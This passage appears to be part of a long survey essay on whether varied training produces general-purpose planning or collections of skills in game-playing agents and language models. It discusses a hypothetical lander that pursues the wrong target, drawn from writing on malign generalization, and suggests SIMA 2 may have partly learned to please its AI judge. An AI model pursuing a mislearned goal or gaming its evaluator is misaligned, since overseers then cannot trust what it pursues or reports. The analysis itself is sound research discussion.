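XLand-MiniGrid reproduces XLand's changing goals and rules on a flat grid, which makes it much faster to run. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent isn't given the goal or the rules and has to work them out from the objects it finds, what happens when it uses them, and a single reward at the end if it succeeds. The simulator can calculate the sequence of subgoals that solves each task, and the paper uses these sequences as an extra training target. Researchers could also use them to test for planning, by checking whether an agent's internal state contains the later subgoals before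 it has reached the earlier ones.

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), agents set their own goals during training, and the researchers then test them on XLand-MiniGrid tasks. The designers still choose which features of a situation can count as a goal, so the kind of variety the agents get in training depends on them. According to the paper, this choice affects which behaviours an agent masters and how hard it finds the later tasks.

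The experiments by Seth and colleagues reveal more about which kind of variety matters, because they varied layouts, objects and recipes separately. *PlayTrain* (2026) describes a way to extend such comparisons beyond a single family of tasks by having language models write whole games. It argues that some methods of learning to learn are now limited mainly by the number and diversity of environments rather than by the algorithm.

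### What the agents show about the four steps

AdA's results partly support the first step. Larger pools helped, and they helped larger networks more, as would be expected if those networks had more room for rules specific to familiar worlds and games. But XLand's tasks are far from each needing a completely different policy. Its more than 10¹⁸ goals draw on about 200 relations, many of which differ only in the colour or shape of an object. An agent that can find and hold a yellow sphere needs little more to hold a purple one. In the extended budget model, such an environment has an enormous N but a modest K, so it may put little pressure on the agent to search.

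The second step has much better support. Stooke and colleagues found that their agent could apply what it had learned to games quite unlike those it trained on. On a set of handmade tasks, it averaged 39% of the maximum score without any practice. With 30 minutes of extra training on each task, it scored 77%, while agents trained from scratch scored about 9% in the same time. Experimenting until a goal is met is also a general procedure, because it works for any goal that the agent can recognise and reach by chance. But these results are as consistent with a collection of reusable skills as with a single method.

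Whether this procedure counts as search depends on whether the agent must evaluate alternatives internally or can try them in the environment. The agent in the cube puzzle generated arrangements and tested them, and it would have done the same for a different goal. But it tested them by moving the cubes in the game, not by predicting the results, so it never produced a plan. Its method was closer to bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is sorted, than to a route planner. AdA experimented more efficiently because it remembered what it had tried. Even so, it scored the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight, although it could see how many remained. An agent that planned its experiments might sometimes give up early reward to learn more for later. The researchers acknowledge that the identical scores could reflect a limitation of the training, but it may also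 be that exploring more would not have increased the total reward in these tasks.

The fourth step has the least support, partly because the designers supplied a goal for every task. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through 500 simple tasks, which had never happened in training. The agent then did almost exactly as well as one that had just started with the new goal, so it had not kept pursuing the old one. The agent's design made this likely, because the part of the network that stored past observations never received the goal. A stronger test would use an agent whose memory includes its earlier goals, as AdA's does.

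The agents carried some tendencies from task to task. The XLand agent often sought out other players to see what they were doing, whatever its goal was. As training went on, it also became more likely to avoid a sphere that a copy of itself wanted, even though this didn't necessarily earn it more reward. AdA showed a less useful tendency in two tasks set in the same world, where the goal was a black cube on the left in one task and a yellow cube on the right in the other. It tended to head for the black cube in both, until a demonstration corrected it. A preference for black cubes would be a very simple standing goal, but a habit of turning left would produce the same behaviour.

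Kinetix comes closer than XLand to the conditions in which a lasting goal could form. XLand changed the goal constantly, so an agent had to read its instructions to do well. The Kinetix agent receives no instructions, and it earned reward in every scene for the same goal of bringing green shapes to blue ones. It now does this unprompted, which may reflect a lasting goal or a set of movement skills that all happen to lead to the same result. As with the coin in CoinRun, telling these apart would require scenes in which the usual movements no longer bring the shapes together.

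## Agents trained across many games and software environments

XLand's controls and physics are the same in every task, whereas separate games, made by different companies, differ in what a button does, what the screen shows and what earns points. Separate games therefore come closer to the training-budget model's assumption that every task needs a completely different policy. The first networks that played many such games well were trained to imitate other agents.

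### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, stack blocks with a robot arm, caption pictures and chat. Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that handles all its data as sequences of tokens, the small units that language models process. A token can be part of a word, a patch of an image, a button press or the force on a robot's joint.

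For the simulated tasks, the researchers recorded specialist agents trained with reinforcement learning. They kept the episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score, and trained Gato to predict each recorded action from what came before it. They didn't train it to predict what the agent would see next, so its training didn't directly require it to learn a world model.

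Gato needs input that identifies the task, because different tasks can look alike. The researchers added an extract from another episode of the same task to the start of a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these extracts came from the end of an episode, so they could show the finished result and act as a goal. In tests, the researchers gave Gato the opening part of a successful demonstration.

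Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100. The number of tasks makes the training look more varied than it was. Of the 596 control tasks that Reed and colleagues list, 254 take place in one three-dimensional environment, DeepMind Lab, and 110 belong to four versions of a collection of simple physics problems.

Gato played 23 Atari games at least as well as the average person. A network of the same size trained only on the 51 standard Atari games did so in 44 of them, and in the other seven, the specialist agents it learned to imitate also scored below the average person. Training on hundreds of other tasks therefore seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. Those tasks may have used up the network's capacity, or they may just have left less training time for Atari, which made up only about a fifth of Gato's training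 data. Reed and colleagues, who kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, suggest that a larger network would do better.

The researchers also held out four tasks from training. They would have liked Gato to learn these from demonstrations in its prompt, but long demonstrations didn't fit, so they fine-tuned it instead, training it further on a limited number of examples. They compared a smaller version of Gato with networks that, before fine-tuning, had been trained only on tasks of the same kind, only on text and images, or not at all.

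Pretraining on all the data helped most when the new task was to swing up a pole on a cart or to assemble parts with a simulated arm. Pretraining on only text and images made no difference with the pole and made the network worse at assembly, but it helped with collecting apples in DeepMind Lab, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than all the others, including some trained on dozens of other Atari games.

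In all of Gato's earlier block-stacking data, the robot arm put a red object on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, whereas a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. Gato could clearly reuse what it had learned about grasping and placing. But general-purpose search should produce a new plan when given a new goal, without needing 500 new demonstrations, which took people almost three hours to record.

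### Forty-one Atari games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. The network was trained on recordings of agents at every stage of learning, which included a lot of bad play, so a network that simply copied them would often play badly.

The researchers therefore trained the network to predict the return, meaning the total reward the player would go on to collect, before it predicted the player's action. It could then learn what players did when they were about to score well and what they did when they weren't. When it played, a formula made high returns more likely than the network's own predictions did:

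weight of R = P(R) × exp(10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

Here P(R) is the probability the network gives to a return of R, and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns. Suppose returns run from −20 to 100 and the network gives a return of 20 a probability 100 times that of 80. The formula multiplies the odds of the higher return by about 148, so 80 becomes the more likely choice. If 20 had been a million times as likely, the network would still almost always choose 20. The target is therefore high but plausible, and the network then picks an action that fits it.

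The input contains no label for the game, so the network has to recognise the game from the last four frames. In effect, it is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a score. It compares possible scores but not the consequences of different actions, and a learned reaction to each combination of frames and score could produce its moves.

Across the middle half of its results, the network averaged 126% of human performance, while the recordings averaged 101%. Agents specialised in one game still did better. Choosing a high return gave better results than plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. The network also learned more from the full set of recordings than from the best tenth, whereas a network that only imitated did better with the best tenth. Bad play is apparently useful training data if the network can distinguish it from good play.

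Lee and colleagues held out five games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders, and fine-tuned the network on 1% of the data available for each. It learned them better than any alternative they tried, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. The baseline without earlier training used a different learning method, CQL, which could explain part of the gap. But CQL also did better with training on the other 41 games than without it, so the earlier training helped. The researchers left open whether any of these networks could play a new game without fine-tuning.

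### When one game helps with another

Both networks did worse on their training games than specialists, but they often learned new tasks faster than a network trained from scratch. Boxing was an exception, and Reed and colleagues think this is because it looks so different from the other games. Lee and colleagues chose their held-out games to represent common types, such as mazes and shooting games, so the 41 training games probably included some similar games.

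Later projects have also had mixed results. *IPR-1* (2025) trained an agent on up to several hundred games and tested it on 50 unfamiliar ones. It reports that experience of different games could help with structural features, such as the camera's point of view, but could hurt when the physical rules were different. For example, a habit that works under one kind of gravity may hurt performance under another.

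The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes skill within a game from transfer to another game. It describes a small language model that learned two or three browser games from rule-based players. In two games it hadn't trained on, the model completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 runs respectively, compared with 19 and 12 for the best alternatives. These gains are large but concern only the first task in each game.

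*NitroGen* (2026) used imitation on a much larger scale, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Software inferred the players' actions from the videos. On unfamiliar games, the resulting agent's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of networks trained from scratch.

The highest scores on new games can also depend on how researchers score repeated runs. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human or better performance on most of the unfamiliar browser games in its test set, but it counts only the best of five runs. An agent with a 20% chance of winning each run would win at least one of five about 67% of the time.

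### Commercial games and SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in everyday language in large three-dimensional games. Like a human player, it sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It trained on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim.

The agent began as Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that can also interpret images. Google DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing the games, mixed with some data like that used to train Gemini originally, so that it would keep its other abilities. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of successful recordings. Google DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for completing instructions and answering questions about what it saw.

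The researchers tested SIMA 2 on two games it hadn't trained on, a Viking survival game called ASKA and Minecraft, where they used 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of these kinds, whereas its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks of two. People who were new to both games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time and the agent to explore badly.

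Neither general knowledge nor practice at games seems to have been enough by itself. Without training on the games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, although the researchers worked hard on the models' instructions. SIMA 1, which had practised many of the same games but wasn't built on a language model, could do little more in ASKA than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. SIMA 2 also had other advantages, including reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

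Gemini had learned from far more varied material than any Atari network, yet it could barely act in a game without further training. This complicates Lee and colleagues' hope, based on their Atari experiments, that larger models and larger collections of recorded tasks would keep producing more general agents. The SIMA Team concludes that skilled action has to be trained separately because it doesn't emerge from passive training on text and images. Once Gemini had this training, though, its general knowledge was very useful in unfamiliar games. When a player asked SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out in writing that this meant the red house and went there. In The Gunk, a game it had never seen, it read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and held down the mouse button to use a suction device.

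Learning to play somewhat weakened Gemini's other abilities. After training, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. The team calls these losses modest. The percentages are relative, so a model that used to solve 60 of the mathematics problems would now solve about 51.

For longer tasks, the researchers had Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. Every so often, Gemini Pro looked at the recent video, reasoned about what to do next and gave SIMA 2 an instruction. Together they built a campfire from a diagram by gathering wood and stone, finding the campfire in a menu and placing it. This resembles the kitchen robot that plans in terms of skills instead of single movements, except that here the engineers separated planning from acting themselves.

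Google DeepMind also had SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations, with Gemini scoring each attempt from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent improved over successive rounds until it scored above 50 on all of them, which counted as success, and it did better than the human recordings on some. Because Gemini judged every attempt, the agent may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. Even so, general competence gave SIMA 2 a start in the new game, but it still had a lot to learn there through practice.

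In some of this training, a goal that persisted after the task was finished would have been a disadvantage. The researchers included examples in which the agent stays still after finishing a task, and in some tests they limited how many actions it could take afterwards.

### Varying the number of software environments

Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning in software environments, which are programs that set a task, respond to the model's actions and check the result. Some are games, and others are online shops, search engines or simulated households. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five environments of these kinds to study transfer.

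*RLVE* (2025) measured how the number of training environments affects performance on new ones. It trained each of four language models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments that generate problems and check the answers. Each larger collection contained all the smaller ones, and the rest of the training set-up was identical. It then tested the models on 50 environments kept out of training. All four models performed better on these each time the training collection grew.

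This resembles the pattern in CoinRun, except that each environment poses a different kind of problem instead of a different level of the same game. It fits the idea that variety favours general methods, but a simpler explanation is that a collection of 256 environments is more likely to include something close to any given test. Raventós and colleagues ruled this out for regression by showing that their network did better than a predictor that only blended the training tasks, but there is no equally clear way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

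The number of environments also doesn't show how they differ. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" for at least three practices: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. It argues that only the third addresses the main weakness of language-model agents, which is that their performance often collapses when the rules change.

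*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another source of variety, the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its task by passing on observations, providing tools and storing its notes. Developers often vary the tasks but keep the harness fixed, so a model could learn habits that suit one harness, just as an agent can learn its way around one maze.

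### No single best way to learn

If varied training produced one general method of learning, that method should work well in many kinds of environment. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several human-designed learning methods in 36 environments selected from a larger AI-generated set. The environments differed in their rules, their rewards and how much the agent could see.

Most of the methods left the language model's parameters unchanged. A second model analysed the agent's attempts, either to infer the rules of the environment or to find mistakes in the agent's behaviour, and then rewrote the agent's instructions or the code around the agent. To choose which versions of the agent to develop further, the researchers either kept only the version with the best score or kept every version that no other version beat on both score and cost.

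The environment determined whether it was better to keep several versions of the instructions or only the best one. In one environment, an agent without any of these changes scored 62.7%. Looking for mistakes and rewriting the instructions raised this to 88.5% when the researchers kept several versions, but lowered it to 52.3% when they kept only the best. In another environment, the same method scored 68.9% with several versions and 75.0% with only the best.

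The gain from using the best single method everywhere also shrank, from about eight points on a set of six environments to three on all 36. The two experiments used different language models, which may explain some of the drop. Choosing the best of four methods separately for each of the 36 environments added about eight points. That figure is probably too high, because picking the highest of four scores after the fact would raise the average even if the methods differed only by chance.

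People designed these methods, so the results don't show what a network would develop through training. But they make it less plausible that one compact learning procedure is best everywhere. In the budget model, a search that needs adjusting for each environment uses more of the budget than one that works unchanged in all of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much models relied on what they already knew. Some of their environments reversed the usual meanings of words, so that poison restored health and water reduced it. When they reversed the wording of ordinary environments without changing the rules, performance fell by 68.8%. An agent that learned everything from the results of its actions would have done equally well with either wording, so these models must have relied heavily on associations they had learned from text. Relying on such associations is usually sensible, but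 it can hide how little the models learn from their own actions.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test meant to make such shortcuts less useful. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and discover what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but R&D World reports that every leading model tested at launch scored below 1%.

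Scores rose sharply within months. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97%.

The harness had a large effect on these scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. One let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

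| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model, so the difference comes from how much of its own earlier work it could use. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that an agent must remember enough to tell which environment it is in. A low score may therefore reflect poor memory of what the agent has already discovered rather than an inability to discover it.

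GPT-6 Astra's play looks much more like planning than the XLand agent's did. At maximum effort and with its earlier reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. An agent that moved things around until something worked would need far more actions. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order. In one game, it wrote a plan to extend one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first.

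In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. These programs search for actions that reach a goal, using a world model that Astra built from its own observations. This is the clearest evidence so far for the third step of the argument, because Astra produced a search suited to a game it had just encountered.

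How the system came to do this is less clear. Programmers have published many path-finding programs, so a language model could learn from their code how to write one, as a reusable skill. Its network might then contain no general-purpose search. But Astra had to work out the rules before it could write a useful program, and it also played well in the tests where it couldn't run any code. ARC Prize measured how well the models played and didn't examine their training, so its scores can't show whether more varied training environments caused the improvement.

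The games also leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult. ARC Prize acknowledges that each game has fixed rules, no randomness, and a definite goal. The agent has to infer that goal, which is harder than being told it, but the game still determines it.

### Uneven abilities

Broad training hasn't produced equal ability across tasks, even when the tasks seem related. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier, non-interactive ARC tests, but only 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three tests. Evidently, a model that can infer rules from examples can't always discover them by acting.

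Games that need quick movement produce a different pattern. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports scores for eight commercial models, not including the newest, on five games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 in Cue Chase but 0.17 in Obstacle Run3D, where none of the eight scored above 0.20. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored higher in some games and lower in others, and its average was lower.

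Robotics shows a similar split between deciding what to do and carrying it out. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Newer models were much better at adjusting their approach in this supervisory role. As with Gemini Pro and SIMA 2, the language model could choose among skills that another network supplied.

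A collection of separately learned skills would produce such gaps, but a system with a general search might too, because search depends on predicting outcomes accurately and recognising a good result. A model can test a guess about the rules of an ARC game in a few moves, whereas the value of a proposed research project may take months to become clear.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers had discussed and scored. The test measures how often a model prefers the same proposal as the researchers did. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

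## Whether broad competence is built from many reusable skills

Uneven abilities fit both accounts, so telling them apart requires a more exact version of the heuristics account. This version makes three claims. First, the system has many skills, each working for one kind of situation or subtask. Second, something chooses among these skills or combines them. Third, the skills serve no common objective, so an observer can't predict what the system will do in a new situation by asking which outcome it is pursuing. Most of the dispute is about the third claim, because a system that searches for plans can also have many skills.

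### A lander that follows red ground

*Malign generalization without internal search* gives the simplest version, an agent that checks which of several situations it is in and runs the stored response. Its example is based on Lunar Lander, a small simulation in which an agent fires thrusters to land on a pad. If the pad is always red during training, the agent might learn three rules. When red ground is to the left, it runs its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50%. When red ground is to the right, it swaps the settings. When red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. If the pad is later blue and a nearby crater is red, the same rules will steer the agent skilfully into the crater.

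The three rules make the agent pursue red things without a search or a stored goal, though an observer might conclude that it has a goal of reaching them, like the maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. Competent pursuit of the wrong target is therefore weak evidence for a search or a stored goal.

In the discussion of the post, Evan Hubinger objected that such an agent does have an objective, but one that differs between situations. The author replied with the case of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to say that this person follows an instruction than that they maximise the probability of a strange combined outcome. If the person counts as maximising that probability, then a calculator also maximises the probability of displaying whatever it displays.

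The two descriptions can lead to different predictions, though. If a boulder stands between the lander and the red ground, an agent that searches for ways to reach red ground should fly around it. An agent with only the three rules will hit it, because none of them mentions boulders.

Three rules are not enough for difficult work, so the post describes a hypothetical agent whose rules call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search, but only when an outer rule called them, and each would have its own target. A commenter pointed out that an agent could have two fixed reactions and otherwise search for the action that leads to the most grandchildren. The commenter saw no important difference between this agent and an ordinary optimiser. That seems right when one search handles nearly everything.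 The rival account holds only if the work is spread over many rules or separate searches.

### General ability as a collection of services

Drexler applies the idea to a whole system of AI services. He pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of that space. The system sends a new task to the nearest service. If the task falls in a gap between tiles, a slower service trains a new service to fill the gap.

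Choosing a service in this way doesn't require planning. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, with similar items close together. A program can compare the list for a task with the lists for all the services and pick the closest. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds on a single processor.

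He also argues that such a system need not have an overall objective, even if every service in it acts rationally. There is no standard way to add up the preferences of different agents, and some services may work against each other by design, as when one proposes a plan and another criticises it. He does not think that practice at an unlimited range of bounded tasks would by itself produce anything like a person's life goals. But he grants that people could combine services into an agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it.

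It is less clear whether any of this applies inside a single network. Drexler's best example is a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to several of them, and during training the experts specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This supports the first two claims of the rival account but not the third, because training adjusted all the experts to improve the same translations. Engineers had also designed the system to be divided into experts.

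In 2019, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all of human knowledge. Large language models have made this much easier to imagine. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he says that his model fits the new reality quite well, even though the technology has moved far from anything he anticipated. His model may still describe how companies combine AI products, but one language model now does work that he expected many services to share.

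### Skills in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a single network learns separate skills, which they call quanta. Each is an indivisible piece of computation that might recall a fact or carry out an algorithm. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If k is a skill's rank in this order, the share of examples that need it is proportional to

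k^−(α+1)

and once the network has learned the first n skills, the error that it could still remove is proportional to

n^−α

The constant α determines how quickly skills become rarer. In a test with 500 tasks, the researchers set α to 0.4, which made the last task about 6,000 times rarer than the first. The tasks were odd-or-even checks on binary digits, like those of Abedsoltan and colleagues, but here part of the input identified the task. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. Because they learned different tasks at different times, the average error fell smoothly.

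Language is harder to explain this way. Michaud and colleagues measured how well language models of different sizes predicted individual words and parts of words. The error dropped sharply at a particular model size for some words, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. This may be true, but we would also expect gradual improvement if the models had no discrete skills at all.

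*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but finds that this model usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to explain why larger networks benefit less when data is limited. Repeated passes over the same text don't add new rare skills for a larger network to learn.

The case for replacing N with K in the training budget was strongest when K was small, but the model also suggests that K may be large. For language, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. If that is the α of their model, halving the removable error takes about 4,000 times as many skills. With α at 0.4, it takes about six times as many. Such a large K does not necessarily favour search, because many of these skills would be facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, that a system cannot work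 out by planning.

The model is also compatible with search. A search procedure is an algorithm, so it could be one of the quanta, and a network might learn it early if it were useful for many tasks. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what the skills are.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68 when they must answer without written steps. The researchers ran a model on one problem, replaced a single component's output with that component's output from another problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In the main model, Llama 3 8B, the components this test identified as important accounted for 96% of arithmetic performance.

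In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer performed most of the computation, and 91% of these matched a simple pattern. For example, one neuron became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made those answers slightly more likely. Each such rule is very imprecise, but together they can single out an answer. If a second rule makes results ending in 8 more likely, the best candidates are 158, 168 and 178. A third rule that does the same for results between 140 and 165 leaves 158, the correct answer.

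To test whether the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. For individual problems, switching off neurons for several of the patterns that each one fitted reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other patterns. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they tested. The rules had developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

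This is strong evidence that a network can get broadly correct results from specialised heuristics. It also shows that the network doesn't need a mechanism for choosing between them. The lander runs one rule at a time, whereas the arithmetic rules all add to the scores of particular answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

The result also counts against the idea that training reliably finds the most compact solution. Subtraction has a short, exact method, yet models trained on very varied text didn't use it. Other researchers have found exact algorithms in small networks trained almost entirely on arithmetic, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In these cases, narrow training produced the general procedure while broad training produced heuristics, the reverse of what the first two steps of the argument would suggest.

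However, the two kinds of network differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a fair test of variety. Arithmetic appears only occasionally in language models' training data. Llama 3 also processes any number up to 1,000 as a single unit, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say models that process digits separately might behave differently.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

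In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions in new ones almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict planets' positions, by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton later explained the ellipses with a single law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them.

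The researchers trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, rather than editing its internals. A network that already represented masses and distances in the right way should learn this task from a few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers then used software to find the formula that best matched the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

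The test may have been harder than it looks, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network may have had no way to learn that part of the law from orbits. That wouldn't explain why distance was missing, though. The software returns a formula even if the predictions follow no law, so the results are better evidence that the network lacked one general law than that it had five special ones. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined why the network failed, a question Vafa and colleagues had left open.

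Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest one explanation. Networks trained to predict moves usually chose legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned only as much about the board as their original training required. Similarly, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can achieve immediate goals without knowing much about what its actions lead to.

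Earlier training didn't always help with new tasks about the Othello board. In one test, the researchers gave every board a random label and trained networks on a few examples. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should then get the same label. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves gave such pairs the same label 70.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for one without that training. Earlier training did raise this figure in four other types of network, so the failure depends partly on the network's design.

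### A planner that nobody built in

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found planning in a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or simulator of the game. Similar agents had behaved as if they planned, but their behaviour alone couldn't show whether they did.

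The researchers looked inside the network for concepts that would be useful for planning, and found that the agent forms plans internally before carrying them out. They could steer the agent's behaviour by altering these plans. The paper describes this as the first evidence from inside a network that an agent of this kind can learn to plan.

The intervention matters because researchers can often detect information that a network doesn't use. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a chess program whose internal activity seems to indicate how safe the king is but may instead reflect the number of pieces on the board, which tends to go with king safety. The same doubt applies to the XLand agent, whose activity revealed whether its goal was met. If changing a plan inside the network changes what the agent does, the agent must be using that plan, or something closely tied to it.

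This is better evidence for the third step of the argument than any of the theorems, but it comes from one game with one kind of goal. The levels vary but all follow the same rules, so exposure to many different games can't be why the agent learned to plan. A more likely reason is that Sokoban is hard to win without looking ahead. The agent's design may also have helped, since it is a recurrent network, the kind for which Ivan Vendrov had accepted the compression argument.

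The researchers changed the agent's plans but not its goal, so they didn't test whether its search is general-purpose. If someone could change the agent's internal target so that it planned how to trap a box in a corner, that would be evidence that its search works for more than one goal. If the agent can only plan how to put boxes on marked squares, its search is specialised.

The Sokoban result doesn't contradict the results on arithmetic and orbits. The arithmetic and orbit networks had to predict the next item in a sequence, and never had to choose actions that would affect their later options. A bag of simple rules would be more surprising in a network that reliably solved long Sokoban puzzles.

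### Changing the mix of training tasks

None of these three studies compared networks trained on more varied tasks with networks trained on less varied ones. Gibson and colleagues did, but the general method they found was counting, not search.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed how often each one came up. Some were parent tasks, again odd-or-even checks on binary digits. Each child task combined a parent's answer with a second check of the same kind. The network wasn't told that the tasks were related. It could learn the parents first and build on them, or learn each child directly.

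Their theory gives every missing skill a priority:

priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of training examples that need a skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given those the network already has. Suppose a child skill is four times as hard to learn directly as its parent. If the child comes up 1.1 times as often as the parent, its priority is 1.1/4, or about 0.28 times the parent's, so the network should learn the parent first. If the child comes up five times as often, its priority is 1.25 times the parent's, so the network should learn the child directly.

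The experiment showed this pattern. When children came up 1.1 times as often as parents, the networks learned the parents first. When children came up five times as often, the networks learned most of the children first. Minniti and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the networks' errors during training in two ways, treating each child either as a separate skill or as dependent on its parent. Treating children as separate skills matched the errors better at the higher ratio, but the two reconstructions were equally good at the lower one. The evidence that networks took shortcuts at the higher ratio is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reused skills at the lower ratio. The researchers inferred all this from what the networks could do at each stage, without editing the networks as the Sokoban researchers did.

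These results are a problem for both ways of counting, because the networks seem to have learned differently at the two ratios even though N and K were the same. If a developer adds many tasks but draws most examples from a few of them, the network may learn shortcuts for those few, even if a reusable skill could cover all the tasks.

### Specialists by design

Engineers can also build a set of specialists deliberately. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) uses a language model to write short programs for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It sorts the problems into a grid by features such as the distribution of distances between cities, and keeps the program that works best on the problems in each cell. It also generates problems that one program solves much better than another, which shows where new specialists are needed.

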